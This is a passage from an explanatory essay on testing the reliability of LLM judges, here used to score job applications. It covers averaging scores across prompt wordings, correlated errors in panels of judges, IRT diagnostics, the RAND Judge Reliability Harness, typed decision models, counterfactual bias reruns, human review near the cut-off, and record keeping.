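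The employer has to lower its cut-off from 4 when it starts averaging scores. Otherwise, an applicant with four 4s and one 3 would average 3.8 and be rejected, although four of the five wordings would have led to an invitation.

Studies disagree about whether repeating calls improves accuracy, as one would expect if $\sigma_r^2$ differs between judges. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) took majority votes over up to seven calls and found no meaningful gain, because single calls already agreed with one another. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), a majority vote over three runs was more accurate than a typical single run, and for two models it was more accurate than the best of the three.

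Averaging can't remove a bias that all the wordings share. If every wording leads the judge to take 0.3 points off for a childcare gap, the average will be 0.3 points too low. An instruction to avoid a bias also needs testing. In one set of tests, when Padolsey told models to avoid position bias, their preference for the second option grew by more than 5 percentage points.

Averaging can also make scores worse if the original template was unusually good. *Paraphrase Consensus* points out that the average beats the original only if the paraphrases' biases are no larger than the original's or cancel out. Neither was true for its robots, which had learned their tasks from one fixed instruction. General-purpose judges haven't been trained on a single template, so they probably have less of this problem. Still, an employer that has refined its template against recruiters' scores should compare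 the average with those scores before switching to averaging.

### Panels of judges

Another option is to combine different models, because the choice of model can matter more than the prompt. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge model explained 8.7% of the variance in scores and the prompting strategy explained 1.2%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also found that the prompt contributed little variance compared with other sources. The employer's five wordings would not reveal how scores vary between models.

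A panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then $k$ judges carry as much independent information as

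$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

judges whose errors are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or about 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An operator wouldn't know in advance which judge was best, so the panel still offers some protection against choosing a poor one. But agreement among the judges was much weaker evidence of a right answer than it seemed. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

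Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and a judge that sides with a large minority of annotators counts as wrong. But such disagreement doesn't explain the whole result, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Rewording the prompt for all nine left the main figure almost unchanged at 2.17, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

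Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Their accuracy averaged 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

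The effective number of judges measures independence, not accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six of these stronger models with five small open ones, the panel had an effective number of 3.83, but its majority vote was right less often than that of the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3%).

Correlated votes can also mislead someone comparing two templates or systems. Ten judges voting on 100 cases produce 1,000 votes, but the votes on each case are correlated. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated all the votes as independent found a significant difference, while a test that counted each case once did not. The employer should therefore calculate its error margins from the number of applications.

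A panel can add more when each judge answers a different question. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) combined ten judges that each scored a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. A simple average of their scores explained 50% of the variation in overall preference scores, compared with 35% for the best single judge. A formula that learned how to weight the judges explained 58%, and its performance dropped less when the researchers distorted the judges' scores. But the preference scores came from a language model playing characters such as a child or a professor, so the study doesn't show how well the method matches real people's preferences. To learn the weights, an employer would need applications scored by trusted recruiters.

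### What the testing tools measure

Several groups have published ready-made methods for testing judges. The methods measure different things, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee stable decisions at the cut-off.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrowed a method that exam boards use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of a student. Here each version of the prompt plays the part of an exam question. The probability that version $p$ gives case $j$ a score of at least $k$ is

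$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k\mid\theta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the quality of the case as the judge perceives it, $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the version separates good cases from bad ones, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a case has an even chance of scoring at least $k$.

Choi and colleagues calculate two main figures from this model. Marginal reliability, $\rho$, is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that reflects differences between cases rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and it should be above 0.7. Prompt consistency, $C_V$, compares how tightly each version groups cases of similar quality under the same score, and it should be below 0.1. A judge that meets the threshold for $\rho$ but not for $C_V$ can tell cases apart but is sensitive to the prompt.

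In a test of seven models with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms in the prompt, no model passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed when it rated the relevance, consistency and fluency of news summaries, but failed on coherence, with a $C_V$ of 0.29. More detailed instructions usually improved $C_V$, though not for every model. On ratings of conversations, replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised $\rho$ to 0.90 or more.

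Neither figure measures how many decisions flip. Suppose a paraphrase raised every score by one point, and no score was at the top of the scale. The same applications would be grouped together, so $C_V$ would be a perfect 0, although everyone with a 3 would now get an interview. The employer would learn more by comparing $\beta_{p4}$ across wordings, because it is the quality at which an applicant has an even chance of an invitation. The method also infers quality from the judge's own scores, so a judge that consistently penalises childcare gaps can have an excellent $\rho$.

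The Judge Reliability Harness is free software from the research organisation RAND that tests how judges respond to changes in the text they judge. It can reword a text, lengthen or shorten it, change its layout, or rewrite it to reverse the correct verdict. It also sends the judge unchanged copies. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used it on four judges in *Judge Reliability Harness* and concluded that layout changes usually harmed reliability more than paraphrases did. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the judges. HarmBench and FORTRESS test whether a response is harmful or unsafe.

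| Change to the text | School essays, scored 1 to 6 | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, sent again | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout, three tests | 35.0% to 52.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |

That conclusion is doubtful for the essays, because judges did about as badly on unchanged copies as on essays with a new layout. They did better on paraphrased essays than on unchanged ones, which is hard to explain except by chance or a difference in how the tests were built. Each test had only about ten texts. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing hurt the judges' performance more than any layout change did.

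The harness is still useful because operators can run it on their own cases. The published cost figures imply that Dev and colleagues spent about $2 or less per judge on each set of texts. Human checking can cost more. When the software inserted violations into 16 transcripts of AI agents at work, a person had to correct 14 of them.

### Judges that write no text

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested typed decision models, a newer kind of judge, in October 2026. These models return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text, so users have no justification to read. Most are language models that developers have retrained for this purpose.

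The researchers had eight typed decision models and seven language models choose the better of two answers. They then added cues that should not matter, such as a fake citation or a claim that most people preferred one answer. As in JudgeSense, they subtracted the verdicts that changed through repetition alone. They called a judge biased on a test if, after this subtraction, a cue had clearly changed more than 5 verdicts in 100.

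Each typed decision model was biased on three to eight of the twelve tests. All eight models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. This bias had almost disappeared from the five language models of 2026. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may be fair, because the rewriting could have made the answers less clear.

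The gap was smaller when averaged over all the tests. The cues changed about 11 verdicts in 100 for a typical typed decision model and about 10 for a typical language model of 2026. The typed decision models were also 37 times cheaper and six times faster, and six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on one of the two sets of questions. Repeatability would again have been misleading. The typical typed decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 language model on eight of eleven tests before the correction for repetition, but on only three after it.

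Low prices make testing easier. At the prices in the study, the employer's 1,200 calls would cost between about 2 cents and $9, although long applications would cost more. The study covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't show how typed decision models would score applications one at a time.

### Checking countable rules with code

Testing a template shows how often its decisions are unstable, but individual decisions still need checking. When a rule involves counting, ordinary code can check it exactly. If the post requires five years of warehouse work, a program can add up the months between the dates in the application and reject a score that contradicts the total. Once written and tested, the program gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run.

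The program can check only whether the decision fits the dates it received. If a language model extracted those dates from a CV, or decided which jobs counted as warehouse work, someone has to check that step separately. Code also can't apply a rule such as "communicates clearly".

### Comparing each claim with the file

The compliance officer can also check each claim in the justification against the application and send back the file if any claim is false. This shows only whether the stated facts are true.

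A person needs several minutes to read each file. An evidence-first protocol speeds this up because it supplies quotations, and a program can confirm that every quotation appears word for word in the application. The officer then only has to judge whether the quotations are fair.

The check misses whatever the justification leaves out, such as the childcare gap.

### Rerunning cases without a forbidden factor

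The employer could find that omission with a counterfactual rerun, which means adding or removing a childcare gap in 500 applications, running them through the model again, and counting how many decisions change in each direction. A clear imbalance would show that the gap affects decisions under this model and template, even if the justifications don't mention it.

Any edit to an application might move its score a little, so sending the original twice isn't a sufficient control. *Compared to What?* (2026) looked at 14 effects that stood out when the control was a repeat of the same prompt, and 12 of them no longer stood out when the control was a paraphrase. The two comparisons also used different statistical tests, so the change of control may not explain all 12.

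Lukassen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they added a note that gave the writer of one answer an identity, such as "refugee". The note changed about 3 verdicts in 100 for a typical typed decision model. A note reading "software engineer" changed about 4, so the first result does not show discrimination on its own. The employer should therefore make a third version of each application with a harmless edit of similar length, such as a reworded hobby. For 500 applications that means 1,500 calls, plus the work of checking that the edits change nothing else.

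Reruns miss factors that nobody thought to test, and they also miss substitutes for a forbidden factor. A judge might ignore the gap itself but mark down applicants who ask for part-time hours, and this could affect many of the same people.

### Human review near the cut-off

It makes sense for reviewers to focus on close calls. When Lukassen and colleagues added their cues, the typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. These figures exclude two tests, in which an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer changed even confident verdicts.

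A single score is a poor guide to which cases are close. With a standard deviation of 0.36, the range within two standard deviations of 3.5 is about 2.8 to 4.2. That includes everyone who scored 3 or 4, which was 450 of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example. If the employer averages the scores from five wordings, the range narrows to about 3.2 to 3.8. The extra model calls could easily cost less than the hours of reading they save.

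In human review, a person decides the cases where the prompt's wording was most likely to have determined the outcome. The reviewer should read the application before seeing the score or the justification, because either can sway their judgement. Reviewers will still sometimes be wrong or disagree with one another.

This check misses mistakes that leave an applicant far from the cut-off under every wording, such as a score of 2 given because of a childcare gap. A reviewer can catch some of these by reading a random sample of clear rejections, but the sample has to be fairly large. If the reviewer reads 100 and finds no mistakes, the true error rate among clear rejections could still be as high as about 3%.

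### Keeping a record

These checks are easier if the employer saves the exact prompt (including the application as the model received it), the model version, the settings and the raw reply. It should also save the score its program extracted, because the program may have misread the reply.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate before giving a verdict, and accuracy in one pairing appeared to rise by 32 percentage points. But when their software couldn't read a first answer, it recorded a vote for "A", and when it couldn't read a later answer, it reused the previous verdict. They hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate and how much from these substitutions. They recommend saving the raw outputs and recording whether the software could read each one.

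The humanities grants case has a similar gap, because outsiders can't be sure which of the two published versions of the prompt produced the answers.

Storing text costs little, but a log of full applications contains personal data that the employer has to protect and eventually delete. The log records what the model received and returned, which a lender would also need to describe the procedure it applied. It can't show why the model gave a particular score. Finding that out requires rerunning the model, which becomes impossible if the provider withdraws it. An employer that uses a provider's model should therefore run its counterfactual tests while the model is still available.
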